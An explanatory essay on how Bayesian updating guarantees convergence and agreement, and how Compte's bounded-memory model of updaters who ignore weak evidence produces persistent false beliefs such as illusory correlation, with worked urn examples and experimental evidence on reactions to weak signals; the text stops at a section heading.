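# How framing, pooling and update frequency shape long-run beliefs and disagreement

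## What Bayesian updating guarantees, and on what conditions

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A person who follows it assigns a probability to each of several competing hypotheses. After each observation, she shifts probability from hypotheses under which the observation was unlikely to those under which it was likely. Economists use the rule as their standard model of learning, and many philosophers treat it as the standard of rational belief. Its best-known consequence is that, under fairly mild conditions, a person who keeps applying it becomes almost certain of the truth, whatever she believed at the start. Two people who watch the same evidence for long enough should therefore come to agree.

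People often disagree even after years of seeing the same evidence. Two midwives may work on the same ward for twenty years and still differ over whether a full moon brings on births. Olivier Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, notes that belief in this lunar effect is not uncommon among maternity nurses, who see more evidence against it than almost anyone else. He finds this hard to reconcile with the Bayesian model, in which the correct belief should prevail after long exposure to data. How serious the conflict is depends on what the Bayesian result guarantees and under what conditions.

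### Bayes' rule in odds form

A hypothesis here is a claim specific enough to determine the probability of every possible observation. A signal is a piece of evidence whose probability depends on which hypothesis is true. A person's prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before seeing the signals, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards.

Suppose someone has placed one of two urns in front of her, A or B, and lets her draw balls from it one at a time, putting each ball back. She knows what each urn contains:

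| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability under B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, A to B | 3 | 1 | 1/5 |

The likelihood ratio of a signal is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A red ball is three times as probable under A as under B, and a blue ball is five times as probable under B as under A. A white ball is equally probable under both, so it is not evidence for either.

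Bayes' rule is at its simplest when she expresses her beliefs as odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. A probability of 80% for A and 20% for B makes odds of 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence affects the result only through the likelihood ratios, which "carry the full import of the evidence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it. The prior enters once, at the start. When signals are independent given the hypothesis, as the draws are here, the likelihood ratio for a collection of signals is the product of their separate ratios.

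Suppose she starts at even odds and draws red, then blue, then red. Her odds on A go from 1 to 3, fall to 0.6, and rise to 1.8, which is a probability of about 64%. If she had drawn the blue ball first, her odds would have gone from 1 to 0.2, then 0.6, then 1.8. The final odds are the same because each draw multiplies the odds by a number that depends only on the ball's color, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

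Grouping the draws makes no difference either. She could wait until she has seen the first two balls and treat "red, then blue" as one signal. That pair has a probability of 0.06 under A and 0.10 under B, a ratio of 0.6, and the last red ball again takes her to 1.8. Or she could wait for all three, whose joint probability is 0.036 under A and 0.020 under B, which also gives a ratio of 1.8. The ratio is the same even if she learns only that the draws contained two reds and a blue, not their order, because three orders fit that description and both probabilities triple. Jakobsen (2025), in *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, lists among the defining properties of Bayes' rule that signals with the same likelihood ratios lead to the same belief, however probable the signals themselves were.

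The result does not require independent draws, though independence makes the arithmetic easier. If each draw affected the next, she would calculate each ratio using the probability of that ball given the balls before it, and the product of these ratios would still equal the ratio for the whole sequence.

A second person who starts out doubtful of A, at odds of 1 to 9, applies the same factor of 1.8 to the same three balls and ends at odds of 0.2, or a probability of about 17%. The first person's odds are nine times hers both before and after the draws. Shared evidence never shrinks that factor of nine, but enough of it can make the factor irrelevant. Once the combined likelihood ratio reaches a million, the first person puts the probability of A at 99.9999% and the second at 99.999%, and hardly any decision could depend on the difference.

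### Why the odds move towards the truth

Whether the combined ratio ever gets that far is a separate question, since a single draw can easily mislead. One draw in ten from urn A is blue, and each blue ball divides the odds on A by five. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the full but short argument that accurate signals outweigh misleading ones in the long run.

He first replaces each likelihood ratio by its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Signals for A now add to the running total and signals for B subtract from it. By the law of large numbers, the total after many draws is close to the number of draws times the average contribution of one draw. So everything depends on the sign of that average. If A is the true urn, the average is

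0.6 × ln 3 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln(1/5) ≈ 0.50

which is positive. A typical draw from A multiplies the odds on A by about 1.65.

Savage's proof that the average log ratio always has this sign starts from the inverted ratio, B to A. If A is true, the inverted ratio averages 1 for any two hypotheses, because weighting each outcome by its probability under A cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities under B, which add up to 1. In the urn example, the average is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The average log of the inverted ratio is therefore at most log 1, which is zero. Inverting a ratio reverses the sign of its log, so the average log of the original ratio is at least zero. It equals zero only if the ratio is the same for every outcome, which means that the two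 hypotheses give every outcome the same probability.

This assumes that every outcome possible under A is also possible under B. If an outcome is possible under A but not under B, learning is even easier, because observing it once rules out B. If A is true, the probability of never observing that outcome shrinks geometrically with the number of draws.

The average gain, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also governs how long learning takes. After four draws from urn A, the total log ratio averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.7, so an unlucky run can leave the wrong urn ahead. After a hundred draws, the average is about 50 and the standard deviation is 8.6. Luck matters less with more draws because the average grows in proportion to the number of draws, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

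### The convergence and merging theorems

Savage extends the argument from two hypotheses to any list of them by comparing them in pairs. He concludes that with abundant relevant data a person "is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth". He adds that she knows this in advance, because her own probabilities before the first draw imply that she will very likely end up nearly certain of whichever hypothesis is true. The two exceptions, which he calls banal, are a hypothesis she initially gave zero probability and a pair of hypotheses that give every signal the same probability.

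The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a more general theorem in 1949 that covers infinitely many hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin between 0 and 1. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, states it for signals drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If no two hypotheses produce the same distribution of signals (a condition called identifiability), the posterior concentrates around the true value with probability 1. This holds for all true values outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

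That exception can be large. In Liang's example, a person is certain from the start that an unknown number equals zero. If it doesn't, she will never learn this, but the theorem still holds because the exception covers every value her prior rules out. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, accepts the related criticism that the theorem gives no way to tell whether learning will succeed for a particular value. Dissatisfied with this, statisticians from the 1960s on looked for conditions they could check for each value. According to *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025), most of that work concerned models with infinitely many dimensions, and the general theory of simpler parametric models had few major developments after the early 1970s.

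*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) bases a philosophical objection on the gap in Doob's theorem. It disputes the folklore that anyone who spreads her belief over all the available hypotheses is certain to reach the truth. Belot argues that this is less true than its adherents suppose, and that the theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality because they require the agent to be sure she will eventually succeed, which is a kind of arrogance. The objection is strongest where the hypotheses form a continuum. With two urns, or any finite list, no hypothesis with a positive prior can fall into the excluded set, and Savage's argument covers each one separately. Even then, some arrogance remains, because the agent assumes that the truth is on the list.

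While Doob's and Savage's theorems connect a person's beliefs to the truth, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 connects one person's beliefs to another's. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes it: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". "Not too opinionated" means that neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible, though they may differ as much as they like over how probable things are. Their forecasts then merge in a strong sense, because the largest difference between their probabilities across all future events, including events about the whole infinite future, goes to zero as they see more common data. Both people are certain beforehand that this will happen.

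QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, follows a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, the sceptic puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 11% and the optimist puts it at 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about one percentage point apart. But the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still differ noticeably over the coin's long-run frequency of heads. This gap shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so reaching 0.05 would take nearly 14,000 flips. People who share the same evidence can therefore disagree simply because they have not yet seen enough of it.

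The lecture uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for this coin because Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers only what the observers themselves expect. Each observer spreads her prior smoothly over all possible biases, so she gives probability zero to the coin's actual bias of exactly 0.65. Merging can also fail outright: if one observer were certain that the bias is 0.3 and the other that it is 0.7, no number of flips would bring them closer.

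Bayesians have used these theorems to answer the complaint that letting people choose their own priors makes belief a matter of taste. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) describes their reply that the choice of prior matters only temporarily, because people with sufficiently similar priors reach consensus as they receive the same growing body of evidence. The two midwives' different initial beliefs about the moon therefore cannot by themselves account for twenty years of disagreement, unless one midwife had ruled out the other's view altogether or the evidence was too limited to settle the matter in that time.

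### What the guarantee depends on

For a finite list of hypotheses and an endless supply of signals, independent once the hypothesis is fixed, the guarantee rests on these conditions:

- One of the hypotheses under comparison is true, and the person gave it a prior above zero. Multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio leaves zero. Where none of the hypotheses is true, she can still become confident of one of them.
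- She knows how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. If she is unsure of those probabilities, even unlimited evidence may leave her short of the truth, and may leave two such people apart.
- The outcomes, in the form in which she records them, still differ in probability from one hypothesis to another.

The second condition is the hardest for her to meet. She can see that a busy night under a full moon favours the lunar theory without knowing how often such nights would occur if the theory were false. Compte distinguishes these two kinds of knowledge and doubts that people have the second kind.

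The listed conditions don't restrict how often she updates or which false hypothesis she compares with the true one. They restrict how she sorts outcomes into categories only by ruling out a sorting that gives every category the same probability under both hypotheses.

### Batching, pooling and framing

Batching means combining several successive signals and updating once on all of them. A person who updates after every tenth ball uses batches of ten. Her batch size determines her update frequency.

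Pooling means merging different possible outcomes into one category, without distinguishing between them. An observer who notes only whether a ball was red has pooled white with blue. Jakobsen uses the word differently, calling an updating rule "pooled" when it is applied to the whole history of signals at once, which is a kind of batching.

Framing is the choice of which hypotheses to compare. She might test urn A against urn B, or against urn C, which is much more like A and has probabilities of 0.5 for red, 0.3 for white and 0.2 for blue.

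For a Bayesian, all of these can affect how soon she learns. If urn A is the true one and she starts at even odds, the average gain per draw gives a rough idea of how many draws it takes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour:

| Comparison and record | Average log likelihood ratio per draw | Draws to reach 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, all colours, updating every draw | 0.50 | about 14 |
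| The same, in batches of ten | 0.50 | 20, at the second update |
| A against B, "red" or "not red" | 0.38 | about 18 |
| A against C, all colours | 0.04 | about 170 |
| A against B, "white" or "not white" | 0 | never |

Batching delays her updates but leaves the evidence just as strong. Pooling white with blue loses some information, because a blue ball was strong evidence for B and a white ball was none, and "not red" averages the two into weak evidence. Moving from B to C affects her learning speed far more than any other change that still lets her learn. Liang makes the general point that a false hypothesis is easier to reject the further it is from the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rivals that resemble the truth take longer to rule out, but the average evidence against them stays above zero, so she eventually rejects them.

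The last row is the exception covered by the third condition. A person who pools red and blue merges the best evidence for A with the best evidence for B. Because the pooled category has a probability of 0.7 under both urns, her record cannot distinguish them, and she will keep her prior forever. This happens only when the two probabilities are exactly equal. If the pooled category had a probability of 0.70 under one urn and 0.71 under the other, she would still reach the truth after a great many draws.

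Compte likewise states that, for a Bayesian, the frequency of updating is irrelevant, pooling does no harm as long as the hypotheses remain statistically distinguishable, and the choice of rival hypothesis does not affect her final belief. These results require her to give every signal its exact weight, even when the signal is very weak. In the comparison of A with C, a red ball has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in A's favour, while a blue ball has a ratio of 2 against it. She arrives at A because she counts the small ratio from every red ball, and red balls come up six times as often as blue ones.

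## A model of an updater who counts only strong evidence

If she ignored the red balls in that comparison because a ratio of 1.2 seemed too weak to matter, she would count only the blue ones, and each would favour urn C even if the urn in front of her were A. Compte's model describes a person who updates this way. She remembers only a rough running tally, not exact odds, and changes the tally only for signals that seem informative enough.

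### From signals to a belief

Compte's updater compares two hypotheses, 1 and 2, and receives a long series of signals that are independent given the true hypothesis. She handles them in four steps:

1. She judges which hypothesis makes the signal more probable, and by what factor. This factor is the strength of the signal, which is the likelihood ratio written so that it is at least 1. A blue ball, with its ratio of 1/5, has strength 5 in favour of urn B.
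2. She ignores the signal if its strength is below a threshold, 1 + β. With β = 0.2, she ignores everything weaker than 1.2.
3. If she counts the signal, she moves her tally, s, by one step: up if the signal favours hypothesis 1, down if it favours hypothesis 2. The tally starts at zero and stays between −K and K. A signal that would push it past either end has no effect.
4. When she needs a belief, she multiplies her prior odds on hypothesis 1 by d^s. The number d is the power of the tally, the factor by which each step changes her odds.

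With K = 2, d = 3 and even prior odds, her belief in hypothesis 1 can only be 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%.

A signal's strength determines only whether she counts it. A signal of strength 50 moves the tally one step, and so does one of strength 1.5. Because the tally is limited, she also forgets how many signals she has counted. When it stands at 2, she can't tell whether she has seen two favourable signals or two hundred. Compte assumes that she is always right about which hypothesis a counted signal favours, so any error comes from how she adds the signals up.

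### Where the tally settles

Ignored signals leave the tally unchanged, so its long-run behaviour depends only on the counted ones. Let r be the ratio of upward to downward moves, which depends on which hypothesis is true. After a long time, the tally steps up from s to s + 1 as often as it steps back down. The frequency of the upward steps is the share of time at s multiplied by the chance of an upward move. The frequency of the downward steps is the share of time at s + 1 multiplied by the chance of a downward move. Since the two are equal, the share of time at s + 1 is r times the share at s. The long-run shares are therefore proportional to r^s:

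share of time at s = r^s ÷ (the sum of r^j for all j from −K to K)

If 70% of moves are upward, r is 7/3. With K = 2, the five values of r^s are 0.18, 0.43, 1, 2.33 and 5.44, which add up to 9.39. The last two make up 83% of the total, so the tally is positive about 83% of the time.

| Tally | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time, 70% of moves upward | 2% | 5% | 11% | 25% | 58% |
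| Share of time, 80% of moves upward | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 19% | 75% |
| Belief in hypothesis 1 (even prior, d = 3) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

This updater's belief keeps moving among the same five values, whereas a Bayesian's odds grow without limit as evidence accumulates. The probability that she holds each belief soon settles near a long-run value. Compte calculates that with five tally values, ten counted signals bring the cumulative probabilities within four percentage points of their long-run values. Further signals hardly change these probabilities, but allowing more tally values does. With K = 3 and the same 70% of upward moves, the tally is positive 92% of the time.

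### Regular and irregular problems

The tally does not necessarily favour the true hypothesis. Compte calls a problem regular if most counted signals favour the true hypothesis, whichever of the two it is, and irregular otherwise.

Suppose 70% of moves are upward under hypothesis 1 and 70% are downward under hypothesis 2. This problem is regular, and she leans towards the true hypothesis about 83% of the time, whichever it is. Now suppose 80% of moves are upward under hypothesis 1 and 70% are still upward under hypothesis 2. If hypothesis 2 is true, she leans towards hypothesis 1 about 83% of the time, and more evidence will not lower that rate.

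The signals in the irregular problem are still informative, since downward moves are more common when hypothesis 2 is true. But a tally of 1 is also more common under hypothesis 2 (25% of the time) than under hypothesis 1 (19%), so it is mild evidence against hypothesis 1. She nevertheless triples her odds on hypothesis 1 when she sees that tally. A Bayesian who knew how often each kind of signal arrives would correct for the lopsided tally.

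Compte judges an updating rule by the decisions it produces. The updater chooses between two actions, one of which is better under each hypothesis, and her prior may be somewhat inaccurate. His Proposition 2 gives a condition under which using the tally beats relying on the prior alone, for every d above 1. It involves two quantities:

- D is the value of r under hypothesis 1 divided by its value under hypothesis 2. It measures how much information one step of the tally really carries.
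- Z is the share of time the tally spends at zero under hypothesis 1, divided by the same share under hypothesis 2. It differs from 1 if the tally is more lopsided under one hypothesis than under the other.

If the prior odds are even and the stakes are equal, the condition is that D exceeds both Z and 1/Z. When this holds, every positive tally is more common under hypothesis 1, and every negative tally is more common under hypothesis 2. In the regular example, D is 5.4 and Z is 1, so she benefits from the tally even if her d is far from ideal. In the irregular example, D is 1.7 and 1/Z is 2.3, so the condition fails. The condition is also harder to meet when the stakes or the prior strongly favour one side.

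### Why ignoring weak evidence usually helps

Counting a signal of strength 1.01 mostly adds noise, because it moves the tally as far as a strong signal does but is almost as likely to move it the wrong way as the right way.

Suppose she counts every signal at first, and 70% of them favour the true hypothesis. She then raises the threshold slightly and drops the weakest tenth. When strength varies smoothly, these weak signals are split about evenly between the two directions, whichever hypothesis is true. The share of counted signals favouring the truth rises from 70% to 65/90, or 72%, and with K = 2 she leans the right way 86% of the time instead of 83%. If only 30% of the signals had favoured the truth at first, the same change would have reduced their share to 25/90, or 28%, and she would have leaned the wrong way 86% of the time.

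Compte shows that a slight rise in β from zero increases D, so each step of the tally carries more information (Proposition 3). The rise also pushes the share of counted signals that favour the truth further from one half, on whichever side it already lies. In every regular problem, it improves decisions on average under any rule by which belief increases with the tally (Proposition 5). Whatever tally the updater requires before choosing the action suited to hypothesis 1, she becomes more likely to reach it when hypothesis 1 is true and less likely when it is false.

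Whether she gains overall depends on how many of her problems are regular. Compte assumes that most are, but gives no evidence on how common they are in life. Proposition 5 also covers only a threshold barely above 1, and a higher threshold can make a regular problem irregular. In one of Compte's examples, signals for hypothesis 1 are often strong and signals for hypothesis 2 are mostly weak. Ignoring only the weakest signals improves decisions in this example too, but at β = 1 she counts only signals for hypothesis 1, and her decisions become as bad as the model allows.

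*Belief Formation* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2012), an earlier version of the theory, gives a more general reason for ignoring weak signals. A signal of strength close to 1 contains very little information, so ignoring it loses very little. Counting it moves the person to a memory state with a distinctly different belief, a change that such a weak signal can't justify. For small β, the loss from ignoring such signals shrinks roughly with the square of β, while the harm from counting them shrinks only in proportion to β, so ignoring them is better if the threshold is low enough.

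In one example, a person has three memory states, one favoring hypothesis 1, one favoring hypothesis 2, and one undecided. If she counts every signal, she spends 9/13 of the time (69%) in the correct state in the long run. If she ignores signals weaker than 2, she spends 25/31 of the time (81%) there. But she may have to decide before a strong enough signal arrives. If she expects only two signals, a high threshold will often leave her undecided. Compte's 2023 model avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited supply of signals.

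Both models assume that people don't choose a new threshold for each question. Compte and Postlewaite imagine a man, Robert, who believes in extrasensory perception because his mother phoned soon after he had thought of her. Each of the many calls that came when he wasn't thinking of her is weak evidence against his theory, and he ignores it. If questions like this, with strong evidence on one side and many weak pieces on the other, are a small enough share of those he faces, the threshold that serves him best overall will still be too high for this one. The 2023 model makes the same assumption about d, which fits Compte's doubt that people know how often each kind of signal would arrive.

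### A rare coincidence

The clearest example of such a lopsided question is whether one rare event makes another more likely. Here the first event is the premise, the second is the consequence, and each occurs in 5% of observations. Under the influence hypothesis, the consequence is three times as likely when the premise occurs as when it doesn't. Under the rival hypothesis, the two events are independent.

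Because the consequence occurs 5% of the time in either case, the influence hypothesis makes its probability 13.6% with the premise and 4.5% without it. Compte's formulas then give:

| Outcome | Probability with no influence | Probability with influence | Strength | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.0025 | 0.0068 | 2.73 | influence |
| Premise only | 0.0475 | 0.0432 | 1.10 | no influence |
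| Consequence only | 0.0475 | 0.0432 | 1.10 | no influence |
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0.9068 | 1.005 | influence |

At β = 0.2, she counts only the coincidence, which can only move the tally up. If there is no influence, a coincidence occurs about once in 400 observations. With K = 2, she reaches the top of the tally after about 800 observations on average and stays there. With d = 3 and an even prior, she is then 90% confident of an influence that doesn't exist. If the influence were real, she would reach the same belief after about 300 observations.

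A Bayesian would draw the opposite conclusion from the same observations. In a typical run of 400 observations with no influence, the two events coincide once, each occurs alone 19 times, and neither occurs in the other 361. The coincidence multiplies the odds that there is an influence by 2.73. The 38 observations of one event alone together divide the odds by 37, and the 361 observations of neither event multiply them by 5.6. The odds therefore fall to about 0.41 of their starting value. After about 3,100 observations, the average evidence against the influence reaches 1,000 to 1.

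Lowering the threshold doesn't help. At β = 0.05, she also counts the single events, which far outnumber the coincidences under both hypotheses, so the tally falls even when the influence is real. At β = 0, she counts the empty observations too, which are about 90% of the total and very slightly favour the influence, so the tally rises again whichever hypothesis is true. No threshold makes this problem regular. The error comes from moving the tally by one step for every counted signal, regardless of its strength, and the threshold determines the direction of the error. Compte notes that a lower threshold would not make his full-moon example regular either.

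Compte presents the rare pair as a case of illusory correlation, a term introduced by the psychologists Chapman and Chapman in 1967. In their experiment, people who saw a series of word pairs later overestimated how often natural pairs such as "lion" and "tiger" had appeared. They explained that such pairs stand out because their members seem to belong together, whereas in Compte's model a pair stands out because the coincidence is much stronger evidence than any other outcome. His explanation therefore also applies to events with no natural association, as long as someone has thought of the hypothesis.

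Compte and Postlewaite point out that their mechanism also differs from confirmation bias. Confirmation bias can entrench any initial belief, including a false belief that there is no influence. Their mechanism favours whichever theory the strong evidence supports. It can therefore lead someone who started out doubtful to believe in the influence, but it can't explain why anyone would wrongly reject a real influence of this kind.

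### A cost for each update

The effort of updating, like limited memory, could lead people to ignore weak evidence. Kominers, Mu and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Paying for Attention*, study Bayesians who weigh the accuracy of a new belief against the effort of computing it. In the model, even a small effort can keep beliefs cycling forever. The effort also makes people respond more to signals about rare events than to signals about common ones, which can leave them permanently overestimating how likely rare events are.

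A much simplified rule shows how both effects can arise. Suppose a person skips any update that would change her belief by less than five percentage points, and each signal she counts multiplies or divides her odds on a hypothesis by three. Starting from 50%, favourable signals take her to 75%, 90% and 96.4%. The next one would take her only to 98.8%, so she skips it. An unfavourable signal would take her back to 90%, so she counts it. However long she continues, her odds move between 1/27 and 27. She behaves exactly like Compte's updater with K = 3 and d = 3, though nothing limits her memory.

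Suppose the updater is trying to learn whether an event happens on 10% or 20% of days, and the true rate is 10%. Each occurrence would double her odds on the higher rate. A day without the event would multiply them by 8/9, which always changes her belief by less than five percentage points, so she ignores all such days. Her belief in the higher rate rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%, where it stays because another occurrence would also move it by less than five points.

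Under this rule, which signals she skips depends on what she already believes. Once she is confident, she skips confirming signals and counts surprising ones, so the rule works against confirmation bias. Compte's updater, by contrast, applies the same threshold whatever her tally. In the rare-event case, both rules still favour the hypothesis whose evidence is rare and strong.

Related models produce similar results, so long-run beliefs that never settle and too much weight on rare events don't depend on the details of Compte's tally. Jehiel and Steiner (2021) let people receive as many signals as they like but remember only a limited number, and also find that rare events get too much weight. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2022), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, limit the complexity of memory and find that the bias in average beliefs keeps fluctuating, with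 a variance that doesn't fall to zero. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, obtain biased and variable beliefs from a cost on the calculations themselves.

### Could she tune the rule to each problem?

The tally itself comes from earlier work on decision rules with a fixed number of memory states, and that work shows how much depends on Compte's assumption that she can't adapt her rule to the question at hand. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run error possible for an updating rule that has m memory states and doesn't change over time. For two equally probable hypotheses, it is

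lowest error = 1 ÷ (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

where γ is the strength of the strongest signal for one hypothesis multiplied by the strength of the strongest signal for the other. For urns A and B, γ is 3 × 5 = 15, so a rule with five memory states can have an error rate as low as 0.4%. Compte's tally with K = 2 also has five states. If B is the true urn, it leans the wrong way 5% of the time.

The restriction to unchanging rules matters because a rule that can vary with time needs only three states to make the error as small as one likes, according to *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023). But such a rule has to keep track of time, which would itself take up memory.

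*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes how Hellman and Cover's rule works. Like Compte's, it moves one step at a time between two ends. It moves up only for the strongest signal on one side and down only for the strongest signal on the other. At either end, an opposing signal moves it away with only a small probability. Setting different probabilities at the two ends compensates for a lopsided flow of signals.

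Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of memory states, there are problems on which every non-random rule with that many states does little better than guessing, while a random rule with only two states is almost always right. But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any single problem, a non-random rule can do as well as a random one if it has a fixed amount of extra memory.

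Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, brought this approach into economics. Her decision-maker doesn't know when she will have to act, and she uses the rule that works best in the long run given her limited memory. When she expects a long wait, she ignores all but the strongest signal on each side, and once she reaches either of her extreme memory states, she ignores nearly everything. As a result, first impressions matter too much in the short run. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Wilson (2014) analyses the rule as a game in which a different player controls each memory state.

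Hellman and Cover's rule and Wilson's both count the strongest signal on each side, however weak. In the rare-pair problem, they would count the single events, whose strength is only 1.1. This makes γ 2.73 × 1.1 = 3, so the best rule with five memory states has an error rate of 10%, whether or not the influence is real. Compte's updater, with the same number of states, ends up believing in the influence in both cases. Limited memory therefore can't fully explain her false belief, which also arises because her rule was not designed for this problem.

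She could do better even with an imperfect design. If she counted every coincidence but only one in 22 single events, picked at random, the problem would become regular. With K = 2, her tally would lean the right way 71% of the time and the wrong way 14%. Any rate between one in 13 and one in 37 would also make the problem regular. But to choose a rate, she would need to know roughly how many single events there are for each coincidence. That number is 38 without influence and about 13 with it, so if she had kept count, she would already know whether there is an influence.

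A Bayesian with unlimited memory doesn't face this difficulty. As Compte and Postlewaite explain, the best response to a signal depends on the other signals only when memory is limited. Compte's result therefore requires both that the updater has few memory states and that the updater doesn't know how often the signals occur.

The second assumption is weaker than it may seem, because a single rule can sometimes work for many problems. Managoli and Prabhakaran suppose that the designer knows only a range of possible signal probabilities under each hypothesis, and that an adversary can pick new probabilities from that range for every signal. Their rule needs at most one extra memory state to match the best error rate possible under those conditions. Its error rate depends on the two sets of probabilities, one from each range, that are hardest to tell apart. If the ranges overlap, no rule can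 guarantee better than an even chance of being right.

Compte's updater faces this kind of overlap if she looks only at the direction of the counted signals. The share of upward moves is 70% both when hypothesis 1 is true in the regular example and when it is false in the irregular one, so she cannot distinguish the two streams with any rule that treats both problems alike. To do better, she has to use what she knows about the question, such as that coincidences are memorable and failures are not.

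Compte and Postlewaite's earlier model allows for some of this. Robert still has one threshold for everything, but he chooses the best action for each memory state in each problem, as if he knew how reliable that state was. Even if his tally on extrasensory perception is as high as it can go, he would not bet on it. The 2023 model removes this safeguard because it also fixes d across problems, so the person forms a false belief from the lopsided tally and acts on it.

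Feedback probably determines which version is closer to the truth. Compte doesn't model how people arrive at their β and d, but he suggests reinforcement learning or evolution. Reinforcement can adapt a rule to one kind of question only if people find out when they get that kind of question wrong. A weather forecaster finds out every day, but Robert may never see a result that shows his mistake, so he can keep using his general-purpose rule on this question even if he would have corrected it on others.

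## Whether people do ignore weak evidence

In laboratory experiments, most people who receive a weak signal respond to it, and on average they respond too much. Compte assumes instead that people in general ignore weak evidence.

### One card from one of two decks

Most experiments on belief updating use some version of the two-urn task, and until recently nearly all of them used fairly strong signals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out that a standard survey covers 21 papers, and none of those that gave people a single signal, equally strong in both directions, used a strength below 1.5. People in these experiments usually moved their beliefs too little. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would move their beliefs too much if the signals were weaker.

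In March 2021, 500 people took part in an online experiment. A computer chose one of two decks at random and showed the participant one card from it. One deck had more spades, and the other had more diamonds in the same proportion. Participants knew the contents of both decks and gave the probability that the card came from each, with a chance of a cash bonus for accuracy. Each person did this 12 times. The strength of the signal, meaning the ratio of the more common suit to the less common one, took 16 values from 1.02 to 20. At the weakest, a deck of 1,665 cards held 841 of one suit and 824 of the other.

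Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and people moved further for stronger signals, but their answers varied too little with strength. On a logarithmic scale, they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The average response fits a simple curve:

perceived log strength = 0.88 × (log strength)^0.76

Both numbers would be 1 for a Bayesian. The curve crosses the Bayesian line at a strength of 1.8, so people overreact to evidence weaker than that and underreact to stronger evidence.

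Rounding could explain part of this. The weakest card justifies a belief of 50.5%, so someone who answers 51% treats it as twice as strong as it is. To check, the researchers ran a second study in 2024 with another 500 people, in which the deck in question had a prior probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The results were very similar from a starting point of 33.3%, where the nearest round numbers are at different distances. Sensitivity to strength was even lower, with an exponent of 0.61.

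Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they pull their estimate of its strength towards a typical value. In line with this, the distortion was greater in people's early rounds, among those whose answers were more erratic, and among those who did worse on a short test of careful reasoning. A person with no idea of a signal's strength would change their belief by the same amount every time. This is the fixed step in Compte's model, so the two theories conflict only over the weakest signals.

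### Basketball, betting and share options

Unlike card decks, most everyday evidence doesn't come with exact numbers. For a more natural test, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to judge a team's chance of winning a professional game. At one moment in each quarter, the fans learned the team's actual chance, then saw whether each of the next four shots went in and gave a new probability after each. A basket is weak evidence about the winner in the first quarter and much stronger evidence in the fourth. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight that a calculator based on past games gave them, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds. The exponent was only 0.41, so the fans were much less sensitive to strength than the people who saw cards.

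The same authors looked for the pattern in market prices, where nobody knows the correct belief. They measured movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability p implied by the price, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. On average, a Bayesian's movement equals her reduction in uncertainty, wherever her evidence comes from. If a price rises by three percentage points and falls back, the movement is 0.0018 with no reduction in uncertainty, so prices that do this regularly are reacting too much.

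The first set of prices came from more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events on the exchange Betfair. The second came from options on the S&P 500 share index with 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. News that arrives early in a game, or months before an option expires, reveals little about the outcome. In all five sports and in the options market, prices moved too much early on. Later, when news was more informative, they generally moved too little. In the options market, the switch from too much movement to too little happened roughly ten trading days before expiry.

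The market data show that weak news affects prices, but they are poor evidence about how many people ignore it. A few attentive traders can move a price while everyone else ignores the news. Too much movement can also have other causes, as the paper acknowledges, such as traders giving too little weight to what they believed before. The cards and the basketball games are better evidence because each person had to respond.

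### Whether people update, and how far

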